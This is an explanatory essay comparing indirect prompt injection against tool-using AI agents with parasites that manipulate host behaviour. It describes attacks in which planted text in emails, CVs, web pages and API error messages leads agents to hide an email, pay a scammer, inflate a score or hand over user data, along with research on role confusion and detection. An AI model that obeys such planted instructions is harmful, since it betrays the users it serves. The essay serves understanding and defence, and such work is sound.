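# Prompt injection in tool-using AI agents compared with parasites that manipulate their hosts

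## Prompt injection and host manipulation in outline

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, worded so that the model acts on it as an instruction instead of treating it as material to work on. The attack matters most for AI agents, which can send email, edit files and spend money. Some parasitic worms, fungi and insects do something that looks similar when they change the behaviour of the animals they live in, in ways that help the parasite at the host's expense. In both cases, a small outside input redirects abilities that the attacker or parasite did not have to build.

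### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool call, reading the result and choosing again until the task is done. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, with named arguments. For an email assistant, the function might be "send message", and the arguments would be the recipient, the subject line and the body. An ordinary program receives the request, runs the function and returns the result as text, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly.

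Suppose a user asks such an assistant whether anything urgent has come in. The developer's program first assembles the context, the single sequence of text the model reads. The developer's instructions and a list of the available tools come first, followed by the user's request. The model reads this and requests the unread messages. The program fetches them and adds them to the context, and the model reads the whole sequence again, now twenty emails longer. It may then open an attachment or look up a date in the calendar, and each step adds more text. When the model has enough information, it writes a summary, which is usually all the user reads.

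By then most of the context comes from strangers. Anyone who knows the user's address can add a paragraph to the context, and that paragraph is in the same sequence of words as the user's request. Models usually distinguish the two, but not reliably.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, included almost exactly this case in a public competition for attackers. A user asks for urgent mail, and one of the messages is a fake marketing email containing instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack shown in the paper, the agent did both and gave the user an ordinary-looking summary. Across 41 scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models of the 2025 generation. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5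 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, which a real attacker seldom can, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even a 0.5% success rate can be useful to an attacker, however, because email costs almost nothing to send.

### Injection and its neighbours

Indirect prompt injection is text that a third party plants in content an agent reads, to change what the agent does. The content can be an email, a web page, a comment in a code repository or the reply from an online service. Tool hijacking is an injection that causes a wrong tool call, a wrong argument or a wrong choice of tool. Marking the deadline email as read is a wrong call. If the agent was going to pay an invoice anyway and the planted text swaps the account number, only the argument is wrong, which makes the harm hard to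 spot in a log. Where two services could do the same job, a planted recommendation may lead the agent to choose the attacker's.

Some injections change only what the agent writes, without hijacking any tool. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) cites an example from the security company Barracuda in which a job applicant's CV contains a hidden request for the screening software to give it a perfect score.

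*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, after the programmer Riley Goodside showed that text given to a model for translation could override the instruction to translate it. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a program pastes a stranger's input into a command and the database runs the result. Database programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for the same fix in language models, but by April 2023 had concluded that it was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on their current architecture.

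Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, a few months after prompt injection got its name. They pointed out that the attacker need not be the person typing, because the attack can come through text that the application retrieves from a web page or email. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and persuades a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim and may have asked only for a summary. This difference matters for defence because a model that refuses every dangerous request can still follow an injected instruction to do something that isn't dangerous but that the user didn't want, such as marking an email as read.

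Prompt injection also differs from data poisoning, in which an attacker gets material into a model's training data. Poisoning alters the model's weights, so it can affect every later user. An injection doesn't change the weights and works only while its text is in the context, unless the agent copies the text into a stored memory that it reads again later, a possibility Greshake and colleagues listed. They also compared injection with backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model in advance, and noted that injection takes less skill and money and needs almost no control over the model. These lower requirements largely explain why criminals have taken an interest in it.

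### Criminal use

The best-documented cases come from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the security company Zscaler published in July 2026. In one, the attackers set up a fake documentation site for a Python library and pushed it up the search rankings, so that a coding agent looking for help with an error might land there. Human visitors saw plausible documentation, but the attackers had also placed text off-screen and in metadata meant for search engines. This text presented a $3 licence key as the way to clear the error and included the means to pay for it. The sum is small enough to pass as a routine cost of the task, and the agent is already trying to fix the error.

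Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it browsing and payment tools with no spending limit, and tested it on the site in a sandbox with 26 different models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No one knows whether any real victim's agent has paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the scam asks for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes.

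Email attackers have changed their methods in the same way. In a phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed, and that Mascellino reported in October 2026, each message carried a password-protected attachment aimed at the human and hidden text aimed at the assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent, and so send the human back to the attachment. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes criminal forums where sellers offer tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, from about $150 a month.

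This evidence doesn't show a wave of successful thefts. Proofpoint says that most reporting on the subject still comes from research and speculation. Google searched several monthly snapshots of a public archive of the web, each holding two to three billion pages, and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. But most of what it found was crude, and much of it was pranks, experiments or attempts by businesses to get AI assistants to recommend them. The problem could be worse than these results suggest, because the archive leaves out most social media and a search for known phrases will miss attackers who avoid them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers Google's findings, also reports that a team at the security company Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign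 of organised tooling. Criminals seem to have adopted the method but are still learning how to make money from it.

Prompt injections can also come from legitimate companies. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud admitted that its service had returned instructions to customers' agents inside error messages, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The text asked for the user's login name, public IP address and code repository, and the instructions the agent was working under. The company called it a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop. No agent is known to have complied.

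### Parasites, hosts and manipulation

A parasite is an organism that lives on or in another, its host, and feeds at the host's expense. A parasitoid is an insect whose young develop on or in a host and normally kill it. Many wasps are parasitoids. Host manipulation is a change in the host's behaviour that the parasite causes and benefits from.

*Mind Control*, a review by Libersat, Kaiser and Emanuel (2018), describes many parasites that manipulate their hosts, including the lancet liver fluke. This flatworm matures in the livers of grazing animals, and its larvae reach ants through snail slime. The larvae then have to get from an ant into a sheep or a cow, which do not normally eat ants. One larva settles beside a cluster of nerve cells in the ant's head. When the evening cools, the ant leaves its colony, climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws on the tip. If no animal eats the grass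 overnight, the ant climbs down at daybreak and behaves normally until the next evening. The larva presumably releases some chemical that causes this behavior, but nobody has identified it.

The second half of the definition, the benefit to the parasite, is there to exclude plain sickness. An infected animal that moves slowly because it is ill has changed its behaviour, but unless the slowness helps the parasite to survive or spread, it is only a symptom. Showing a benefit takes measurement. One parasitoid wasp leaves its cocoon under a ladybird, which stands over it and twitches. Libersat and colleagues report that roughly 65% of cocoons with a living guard survive attacks by a predatory insect, against 15% at best for cocoons without one. (Some of these ladybirds recover afterwards, which is why the definition of a parasitoid needs the word "normally".)

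An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as its colour, size and habits. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that genes also have effects beyond the body that carries them. A beaver's dam is as much a product of beaver genes as the beaver's teeth are. By the same reasoning, genes in one organism can influence the behaviour of another. The ant climbs with its own legs and nerves, but it does so because flukes whose ants climbed got into more sheep and left more offspring. The explanation for the climb therefore includes the fluke's genes as well as the ant's.

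An injected agent presents the same puzzle. The agent issues the payment with the user's credentials, through a tool that the developer supplied, and a log would show only the agent's actions. But the agent sends that payment to that account because of a paragraph that a stranger wrote.

### Narrow interventions

The fluke and the fake documentation page are both narrow interventions, which are inputs that carry little information compared with the behaviour they set off, because the host supplies the rest. One way to think about this information is as the length of the instructions needed to produce the behaviour from nothing. For the ant, those instructions would have to cover the coordination of six legs on a swaying stem. The fluke provides none of that, since ants can already climb. The attackers behind the $3 licence key needed an agent that could operate a browser and complete a purchase,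 and a few sentences to give it a reason to do so. They did not have to write a program to carry out those steps.

Greshake and colleagues suggested early on that attackers might not have to script the details of an attack, because a model given only a goal could work out the steps. If so, the more an agent can do unaided, the less an attacker has to supply.

A narrow intervention can still be long or powerful. Alibaba Cloud's message ran to 7,153 bytes, several pages of text, yet it left the agent to find the login name, the repository address and other details itself. The jewel wasp's sting leaves a cockroach able to groom and right itself but hardly ever to start walking, which is enough to doom it. The definition excludes conventional malware, which brings its own code and uses the victim's machine only as a place to run it. It also excludes a parasite that cripples its host by eating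 the muscles, because this destroys the host's ability to act without redirecting its behaviour.

### Two questions

Prompt injection clearly resembles the way parasites manipulate their hosts, but the resemblance is easy to overstate. The comparison is useful only if it helps with one of two practical problems.

The comparison might first help with classifying attacks. Greshake and colleagues classified injections mainly by the harm they do, such as data theft, fraud or the spread of malware, so that the scheme would outlast changes in technique. Libersat and colleagues classify parasites by what changes in the host: its navigation, its guarding of the parasite's young, its drive to move, or its dealings with its own colony. Classifying injections by which part of an agent's decision they alter might help defenders decide where to put a barrier, which they can't learn from a list of harms.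 The biological categories would add nothing if they only renamed the existing ones.

The second question is whether hosts' defences against manipulative parasites point to engineering that works. Hosts have lived with these parasites for millions of years, and natural selection has favoured those that resist. An engineering counterpart to a host defence has to lower the attack success rate and keep it low against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defended agent responds. It also has to preserve utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. A software filter's resemblance to an immune response is not evidence that it meets either requirement. An assistant that never opens email is safe from injection by email, but it can't complete tasks that require reading email.

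## How parasites redirect behaviour with small interventions

Many animals behave oddly when a parasite infects them, but biologists know how the parasite causes this in only a handful of cases, and the most famous cases are not the best understood. This matters for any comparison with prompt injection, because biologists can't judge how small a parasite's intervention is until they have identified it.

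### Telling manipulation from illness

Sickness or an immune response that disturbs the host's nerves can look like manipulation. The parasitologist Robert Poulin proposed four criteria for recognising when a change in the host's behaviour is an adaptation of the parasite in *"Adaptive" changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals* (1995). The change should be complex and suit the parasite's needs too well to be an accident. Unrelated parasites should have evolved something similar, and the change should improve the parasite's survival or its passage to the next host.

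Helluy and Thomas (2010), in *Parasitic manipulation and neuroinflammation*, describe a flatworm that infects gammarids, which are small shrimp-like crustaceans. When disturbed, an infected gammarid swims up towards the light, while a healthy one stays down. Birds eat more of the infected animals, and the worm reproduces in birds. The change in behaviour appears only after a few weeks, once the larva in the gammarid's brain is mature enough to infect a bird. A thorny-headed worm that also ends up in birds has much the same effect on a related gammarid species, although it lives in the body cavity and not the brain.

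Other well-known cases have not been shown to meet the last criterion. Sticklebacks that carry the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* become bolder around predators, which should help the worm reach the fish-eating birds it breeds in. Biologists have studied this pair for decades, but Berger, Laroche and colleagues (2021) point out in *The parasite Schistocephalus solidus secretes proteins with putative host manipulation functions* that no one has demonstrated the benefit to the worm. The fish may behave differently because it is carrying a heavy parasite, or because its immune system has finally responded.

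Poulin's criteria help to decide whether a change benefits the parasite, but not how the parasite causes it. *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour* (Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin, 2018) argues that most studies establish the parasite's presence and a change in the host's chemistry, then speculate about how the two are connected. In one of its examples, mice infected with the parasite *Leishmania* behaved anxiously, and months after infection their brains contained altered levels of immune signalling molecules. A mouse's body would respond to an infection whether or not the parasite was manipulating it, so these findings don't show manipulation.

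Herbison and colleagues trace four host-parasite pairs step by step, from infection to changed behaviour. The goal is to find a "manipulation factor", a substance that the parasite releases and that alters the host's physiology in the parasite's favour. They could say what the parasite releases and what it acts on only for the jewel wasp and its cockroach host. They compare this gap in knowledge to knowing that smoking raises dopamine in the brain without having heard of nicotine.

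Researchers can test a suspected factor by removing it to see whether the behaviour disappears, or by giving it to an uninfected animal to see whether the behaviour appears. They have been able to do either experiment with only a few parasites.

### The jewel wasp

The larva of the jewel wasp feeds on a living cockroach for days, so its mother has to supply one that won't leave. She stings the cockroach in the thorax, which disables its front legs for a minute or two, and then in the head. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour while the wasp looks for a burrow. After that, it rarely walks off on its own. The wasp breaks its antennae, drinks from the stumps, and leads it by one of them to the burrow. There she lays an egg on its leg and seals the entrance.

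Insects have a chain of nerve cell clusters, called ganglia, running the length of the body. In a cockroach, the ganglia in the thorax produce the rhythm of walking. Two ganglia in the head, the brain and the sub-oesophageal ganglion beneath the gullet, influence when walking starts and how long it lasts.

Haspel, Rosenberg and Libersat (2003), in *Direct injection of venom by a predatory wasp into cockroach brain*, found venom inside the head ganglia of stung cockroaches. They injected wasps with radioactively labelled amino acids, which the wasps built into their venom, and then traced the radioactivity in cockroaches the wasps had stung. Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023), in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior*, report that about 80% of the venom goes to the brain, and that most of this lies in and around the central complex, a region that helps control walking.

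The wasp finds her target by feel. *Wasp Voodoo Rituals, Venom-Cocktails, and the Zombification of Cockroach Hosts* (Libersat and Gal) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the cockroach's brain with a pellet of agarose, a kind of jelly. If the pellet was firm, the wasp stung for the normal length of time and injected venom into it. If it was soft, she kept searching and injected no venom into it. *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion* (Gal and Libersat, 2010) reports that when the lower ganglion was removed instead, the head sting lasted 196 seconds on average, compared with 39 seconds in cockroaches given only a sham operation.

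Two years earlier, the same researchers had tested what a stung cockroach can still do. Yong (2008), in *The wasp that walks cockroaches*, reports that they put cockroaches in a chamber with an electrified floor. The leg muscles of stung cockroaches contracted normally when shocked, but an hour after the sting the animals needed almost five times the usual voltage to make them walk away, and after four hours they needed ten times. The response returned to normal after 72 hours. In water, healthy cockroaches spent about 90% of the time swimming. Most stung ones also started to swim, but kept it up for only about ten seconds in every minute. Tiredness doesn't explain this, because the same animals kicked as vigorously as healthy ones when the researchers turned them upside down. Their flight muscles also worked normally.

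So a stung cockroach can walk. It needs a much stronger reason to start, and it gives up sooner.

Gal and Libersat then milked venom from wasps and injected it into the lower head ganglion of cockroaches that had not been stung. These cockroaches spent about 0.1 minutes exploring a new arena, compared with 7 minutes for cockroaches injected with salt water. When touched, they fled 1.5 cm instead of 27 cm. Each group had only five animals, but the differences were large, and the venom-injected cockroaches behaved almost exactly like naturally stung ones. Injecting the local anaesthetic procaine into the same ganglion had a similar effect, which wore off within an hour. In stung cockroaches, the core of this ganglion fired at about half its normal rate.

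Later work has complicated the 2010 account, which centred on one small ganglion. Rana and colleagues point out that procaine also silences nerve fibres that pass through the lower ganglion on their way from the brain to the legs, so the anaesthetic may have blocked signals from the brain. They injected 27 nanolitres of venom into the brain's central complex and recorded its activity. Firing dropped for about ten minutes, recovered for up to 25 and then fell again for the rest of the two-hour recording. Neurons running down to the thorax were also less active in stung cockroaches. Libersat and colleagues report that venom in either the central complex or the lower ganglion is enough to reduce walking. In the 2010 experiments, venom injected into the brain did not reduce walking and, if anything, increased it. The most likely explanation is a difference in where the needle was placed, since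 some parts of the brain promote walking and others seem to restrain it.

The venom is less selective than the early tests suggested. *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom* notes that a stung cockroach doesn't react when the wasp snaps off its antennae, or when the larva later pierces its skin to feed. ASBMB's *Wasp venom causes slow burn in roach brain* reports that biochemists have identified hundreds of components in the venom. Dopamine probably causes the grooming, but nobody has worked out which components cause the long lethargy. The venom may interfere with the octopamine system, which is involved in insect movement, because a drug that mimics this chemical messenger partly restores walking.

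The jewel wasp's venom has a narrow effect: it lowers the cockroach's drive to walk but leaves the ability intact. Most parasitoid wasps paralyse their prey, but a jewel wasp that did so would have to carry an animal larger than herself. Instead, the cockroach walks to the burrow, though she has to pull it by the antenna all the way because the venom alone would leave it where it was.

### One gene and the height at which caterpillars die

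Gypsy moth caterpillars infected with a baculovirus climb to the tops of trees, die and liquefy, and the virus rains down on leaves that other caterpillars eat. In *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011) identified a viral gene behind the climb. According to Penn State, healthy gypsy moth caterpillars also climb into the foliage at night to feed, then spend the day hidden from birds in soil or cracks in the bark. Infected caterpillars make much the same climb but do not come back down.

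The gene, called *egt*, codes for an enzyme that inactivates 20-hydroxyecdysone, the hormone that controls moulting. National Geographic's *Liquefying virus uses one gene to make caterpillars climb* describes how Hoover and Grove removed *egt* from the virus and infected caterpillars with the altered version. The caterpillars still died of the infection, but at the bottom of their containers. When the researchers put the gene back, infected caterpillars climbed again. Deleting a gene can damage a virus in other ways, but if such damage had stopped the climbing, restoring *egt* would not have brought it back.

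This is the cleanest removal experiment in the field, but it shows only that *egt* is necessary. It doesn't show that the gene would make an uninfected caterpillar climb, and the virus does much else to the caterpillar, including consuming most of its tissue. It is also unclear how the enzyme produces the behaviour. Hoover suggested that caterpillars climb when 20E rises before a moult, and that the virus inactivates enough of the hormone to stop the moult but not the climb. Penn State's account mentions an older finding that *egt* keeps caterpillars feeding, and healthy caterpillars climb the tree to feed.

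Later experiments on other species suggest that the result is less general than it first appeared. In the beet armyworm, deleting *egt* from one baculovirus also reduced climbing, but *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* attributes this to earlier death. Caterpillars infected with the altered virus died before they reached the stage at which climbing normally begins. If so, *egt* contributes to the climb only by keeping the caterpillar alive long enough to make it.

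Ros, van Houte and colleagues (2015) asked in *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease* whether the gene *egt* plays the same role across baculoviruses. It appears not to. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* lists two viruses in which deleting *egt* leaves the host's behaviour unchanged. One of them also infects the beet armyworm, so the same caterpillar species gives different results with different viruses. In that case, *egt* affected an earlier climb associated with moulting but not the climb before death. If gypsy moth caterpillars died at about the time they were due to moult, the two climbs would be easy to confuse.

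*Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts*, a 2024 review, describes a fungus that inactivates the hormone 20E in caterpillars with a different enzyme. The caterpillars stop moulting but don't seem to climb. This counts against the simplest hormonal explanation, that removing 20E is always enough to make caterpillars climb.

The effect of deleting a second baculovirus gene, *ptp*, is easy to overinterpret. Silkworms infected with their baculovirus normally become restless, but they don't if the virus lacks *ptp*. The gene codes for an enzyme, and researchers expected the enzyme's activity to cause the restlessness, but *The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase to Induce Enhanced Locomotory Activity* found that the activity wasn't needed. The protein is a structural part of the virus particle, and without it the virus infects several tissues poorly, especially the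 brain. The gene may therefore affect behaviour indirectly, by helping the virus infect the brain.

An ancestor of the virus seems to have picked up both genes from one of its insect hosts, which would help explain why the virus has an enzyme so well matched to a caterpillar's hormone. The case for a narrow intervention is good for the gypsy moth, but not for baculoviruses in general. In the gypsy moth, one enzyme acting on one hormone determines whether the caterpillar dies at the top or the bottom.

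### The spider's last web

Some wasps lay an egg on the abdomen of an orb-weaving spider. The larva feeds from the outside through small holes in the spider's skin, and the spider usually goes on building ordinary webs. Shortly before the larva is ready to pupate, the spider builds a different web with few threads and nothing to catch prey. The larva then kills the spider and hangs its cocoon from the new web.

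In *Spider manipulation by a wasp larva* (2000), William Eberhard described parasitised spiders that repeated one early part of their normal web-building routine many times and left out almost everything that should have followed. The larva had somehow changed which parts of the existing routine the spider carried out, without supplying a new design.

*Proximate mechanism of behavioral manipulation of an orb-weaver spider host* (Kloss, Gonzaga and colleagues, 2017) proposes a mechanism that again involves 20E, which also controls moulting in spiders. Before a moult, an orb-weaver builds a simple, sturdy web and sits motionless in it for days while it is vulnerable. The researchers compared webs from two *Cyclosa* species in the Brazilian rainforest. The normal web of one species had about 45 radii (the threads that run out from the centre) and 23 turns of spiral. Its moulting web had about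 9 radii, the web that a parasitised spider built for the wasp's cocoon had about 8, and neither had a spiral. The other species showed the same pattern.

They then measured 20E in spiders without larvae, spiders that carried younger larvae and still built normal webs, and spiders that had just built a cocoon web. In both species, only the spiders with cocoon webs had raised levels, though each group had just 4 to 11 spiders. Ordinary moulting can't explain the result in at least one species, because all the females collected were adults, which don't moult.

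The hormone rises in the right animals at about the right time, which is suggestive, but Herbison and colleagues complained about this kind of evidence. The researchers measured the hormone in spiders killed the day after building the web, so it could have risen before or after the behaviour changed. The larvae did not contain an unusual amount of 20E. Kloss and colleagues suggest that the larva may already have passed the hormone to the spider, or may inject a precursor from which the spider makes its own. They did not test whether injecting 20E into a healthy spider changes the web it builds.

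In later work that Kloss and colleagues cite, Eberhard removed larvae from their host spiders. Spiders that had already built the modified web gradually returned to something like their normal design. The larva is therefore needed to maintain the effect, and the spider keeps its ability to build an orb. The larva's secretions remain unidentified.

Moulting hormone probably doesn't fully explain the behaviour across spider species either. *A Parasitoid Wasp Induces Overwintering Behaviour in Its Spider Host* examined two other species attacked by one kind of wasp. Parasitised spiders of one species built the structure they normally make before winter, and those of the other built one they make both before winter and when they lay eggs. Kloss and colleagues expect moulting hormone to be low before a cold, inactive season, so they suspect that other substances are involved. Some cocoon webs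 also have features that nobody has seen in the webs of healthy spiders.

The evidence is stronger for a pattern in behaviour. In many of these pairs, the spider builds a protective web that it already knows how to build, but at a time when only the larva benefits from it. This looks like a narrow intervention even without an identified chemical, because a larva that feeds through a few holes in the spider's skin has no plausible way to control where each thread goes.

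### The fungus in the ant

*Ophiocordyceps* fungi produce what may be the best-known manipulation of a host. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen et al., 2011) describes infected ants in a Thai rainforest that leave their nests in the canopy, come down to the low vegetation and bite into the veins on the undersides of leaves, where they die with their jaws locked. The fungus would do badly inside the nest because the other ants clean up infections. Outside, it can grow out of the corpse and drop spores on ants foraging below.

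The fungus appears to manipulate the ant's behaviour without invading its brain. In *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks* (2017), Fredericksen and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct the tissue of infected ants in three dimensions. They found fungal cells throughout the body, packed around the muscle fibres and joined in networks, but none in the brain. According to *Mechanisms behind the Madness*, a 2021 review, the fungus spreads through muscle for weeks but stays out of nervous tissue until the ant is dead. Several other fungi that manipulate insects invade the brain while the host is still alive.

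The muscles also deteriorate. *Specialist and Generalist Fungal Parasites Induce Distinct Biochemical Changes* describes severe wasting of the fibres in the ant's head, with fungal cells between them, and suggests that chemicals secreted by the fungus cause the damage.

The intervention is physically large, since by the end a fungal body has grown inside the ant. But *Ophiocordyceps* also has to feed on the ant and later grow out of it, and much of the fungus may be there for those purposes rather than for the manipulation. The ant still uses its own legs and senses on the long walk to a suitable leaf, and a small amount of some chemical reaching the brain from outside it could conceivably trigger that walk. Berger and colleagues list two candidate substances that the fungus releases, but nobody knows what either does in the ant.

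The bite is a worse fit because healthy ants aren't known to clamp on to leaves and die there. The parasite surrounds and degrades the jaw muscles, so it may produce part of this behaviour physically rather than by triggering something the ant already does. Current evidence doesn't show that *Ophiocordyceps* works through a narrow intervention, though one component of what it does might turn out to be narrow.

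### Toxoplasma and the fear of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that infects many mammals but reproduces sexually only in cats. Rats and mice pick it up from cat faeces, and if a cat eats an infected rodent, the parasite can reproduce sexually again. In *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific to aversion of cat odors* (2007), Vyas and colleagues reported that infected rats and mice lost their innate aversion to the smell of cats and were even attracted to it. The infected animals could still smell and learn to fear things, and they showed no general drop in anxiety.

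*Toxoplasma* would be among the most precise manipulators known if it removed only the fear of cats, but Boillat and colleagues found broader effects when they tested a wider range of behaviour in mice (*Neuroinflammation-associated aspecific manipulation of mouse predator fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, 2020). Infected mice were less anxious in general, explored more, and also lost their aversion to predators other than cats. Mice with more parasite cysts in their brains had larger changes in behaviour, which the researchers linked to inflammation.

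The disagreement matters because a generally fearless mouse will also get eaten by foxes and owls, in which the parasite cannot complete its life cycle. General fearlessness could still benefit *Toxoplasma* if cats catch enough of these mice, but it no longer looks tailored to the parasite's needs, which was one of Poulin's criteria. Differences in how heavily the animals were infected may explain some of the disagreement, since a light infection could leave most of a mouse's fears intact while a heavy one disturbs many of them.

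The mechanism is also unknown, so it cannot help to choose between the two accounts. One proposal is that infection raises testosterone, which changes gene regulation in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Another is that the parasite's cysts produce an enzyme needed to make dopamine. Herbison and colleagues place *Toxoplasma* among the cases with no identified manipulation factor, and note that Vyas, in a review of the possible pathways, called them "narratives".

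Inflammation alone doesn't show that a change in behaviour is an accidental side effect. In the gammarids that swim towards the light, Helluy and Thomas found signs of an immune response where the worm touches the brain, including raised levels of an enzyme that produces nitric oxide. They compared only 8 affected brains with a single mature larva and 3 brains from normally behaving animals, so this is weak evidence about cause. Still, these gammarids aren't generally sick, and only a few of their responses change.

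The ladybirds that guard a wasp's cocoon are a better example. Mangold and Hughes (2021), in *Insect Behavioral Change and the Potential Contributions of Neuroinflammation*, describe a virus that passes from the wasp larva to the ladybird and multiplies in the supporting cells of its brain. The ladybird recovers its normal behaviour as the virus clears. If the virus causes the guarding, the wasp's offspring benefits from something close to a brain infection. A parasite can evidently benefit from inflammation, and natural selection could favour parasites that provoke it in useful ways.

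### Which interventions are narrow

The evidence that a small intervention redirects behaviour is strongest for the jewel wasp, because researchers reproduced the effect by injecting its venom into healthy cockroaches. The gypsy moth virus has the next strongest evidence, from experiments that removed and restored a single gene, although results from other baculoviruses show that little can safely be assumed from one virus and its host. The webs suggest that the spider's larva also belongs in this group, but its place is more provisional because the hormone is only a suspected cause.

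These three parasites rely on the host's existing behaviour to different degrees. The larva uses the spider's whole building routine. The virus uses a climb that the caterpillar makes every night. The cockroach can still walk, but the wasp has to steer it, so her intervention continues well after the sting.

*Ophiocordyceps* and *Toxoplasma* do not currently qualify as parasites that redirect behaviour with small interventions. No one has isolated a small signal from the large mass of *Ophiocordyceps* that might be producing it, and some of the fungus's effect looks like muscle damage. *Toxoplasma* may supply very little, but it isn't clear that it redirects any particular behaviour. A general loss of caution would leave a mouse's abilities intact, but it would still be a poor example of a narrow intervention, because a brain infection can disturb many behaviours without targeting any of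 them. *Toxoplasma* would qualify if a single substance from it made an uninfected rat lose only its fear of cats.

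## How a short injected text redirects an agent

The jewel wasp is the best-understood manipulator because researchers traced its venom to particular parts of the cockroach's nervous system and then reproduced the effect with a needle. Similar experiments are much easier on a language model whose weights are public, because researchers can record every number it computes, overwrite some of them and run it again from the same starting point. Several groups have done this with prompt injection. They understand fairly well what happens in small models on simple tasks, but their account of large agents is much less complete.

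### One sequence of text

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop in a notation that also makes the attack easy to state. The history, Hₜ, is everything in the context before step t. The model reads Hₜ and chooses the next action, aₜ. The tool returns an observation, oₜ, and the program adds aₜ and oₜ to the history, which becomes Hₜ₊₁.

An attacker who controls a web page or an email can change only the observation in this loop. The agent receives a contaminated observation o′ₜ instead of the clean observation oₜ, usually the same content with planted text added. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the tools and the model's weights stay the same. But the model now chooses its next action from a contaminated history, H′ₜ₊₁, and the attack works if the planted text makes the harmful action likely enough that the agent takes it. The text also stays in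 the history, so an agent that ignores it at one step may still act on it later.

The observation o′ₜ also contains the information that the agent needs for the user's task, as He and colleagues point out, so the agent can't protect the user simply by stopping. It has to ignore the injected text and use the rest.

A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates these in a series of layers, usually several dozen. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token draw information from the tokens before it, in proportions that the model computes as it processes the text. Developers put special tags around the system instructions, the user's messages and the tool results to mark their source, and they train the model to give each of these a different authority. But the tags are also tokens,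 and nothing in the standard architecture prevents the model from drawing on a sentence in a tool result exactly as it would draw on the user's request when it chooses an action. The model has to learn to separate the two in training, and it learns this imperfectly.

### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have the intended effect inside the model. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from the model's activations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might learn to recognise the style of a user's message instead of the tag around it. To prevent this, they put the same passages from web pages inside each kind of tag (system, user, tool result, the model's private reasoning and its final answer), so the probe could learn only what the tags did to the activations.

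Ye and colleagues then took user messages from 200 real conversations and tagged them as tool results. Despite the tags, in four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output. In another test, a model's reasoning about how to grow tomatoes scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when tags marked everything as coming from the user. Style and tags seem to feed the same internal signal, and style has the stronger effect when they conflict. The researchers call this role confusion. On their account, a command in a web page can hijack an agent because it sounds like something a user would write.

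To test whether role confusion predicts obedience, the researchers had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to a stranger. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different wordings, some of which falsely attributed it to the user. They sorted 1,000 attempts by "Userness", the probe's estimate of the probability that the command was user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest.

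This correlation is strong, but it doesn't establish that Userness causes obedience, because the wording could affect the two separately. A second experiment comes closer to showing cause. The researchers took harmful requests and added text that imitated the target model's private reasoning and argued for compliance. When another model rewrote this text in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so compliance evidently didn't depend on the argument's merits.

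The rewriting experiment shows that style causes obedience, at least for forged reasoning, but not that it does so through the internal role signal. Showing that would require changing the signal while keeping the text the same.

### What the activations reveal

Other researchers have looked for traces of the injection itself. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded a model's activations after it had read the user's request, and again after it had read an outside document. They trained a classifier on the difference between the two. On six models, it separated clean documents from those with planted instructions almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random poisoned document above a random clean one.)

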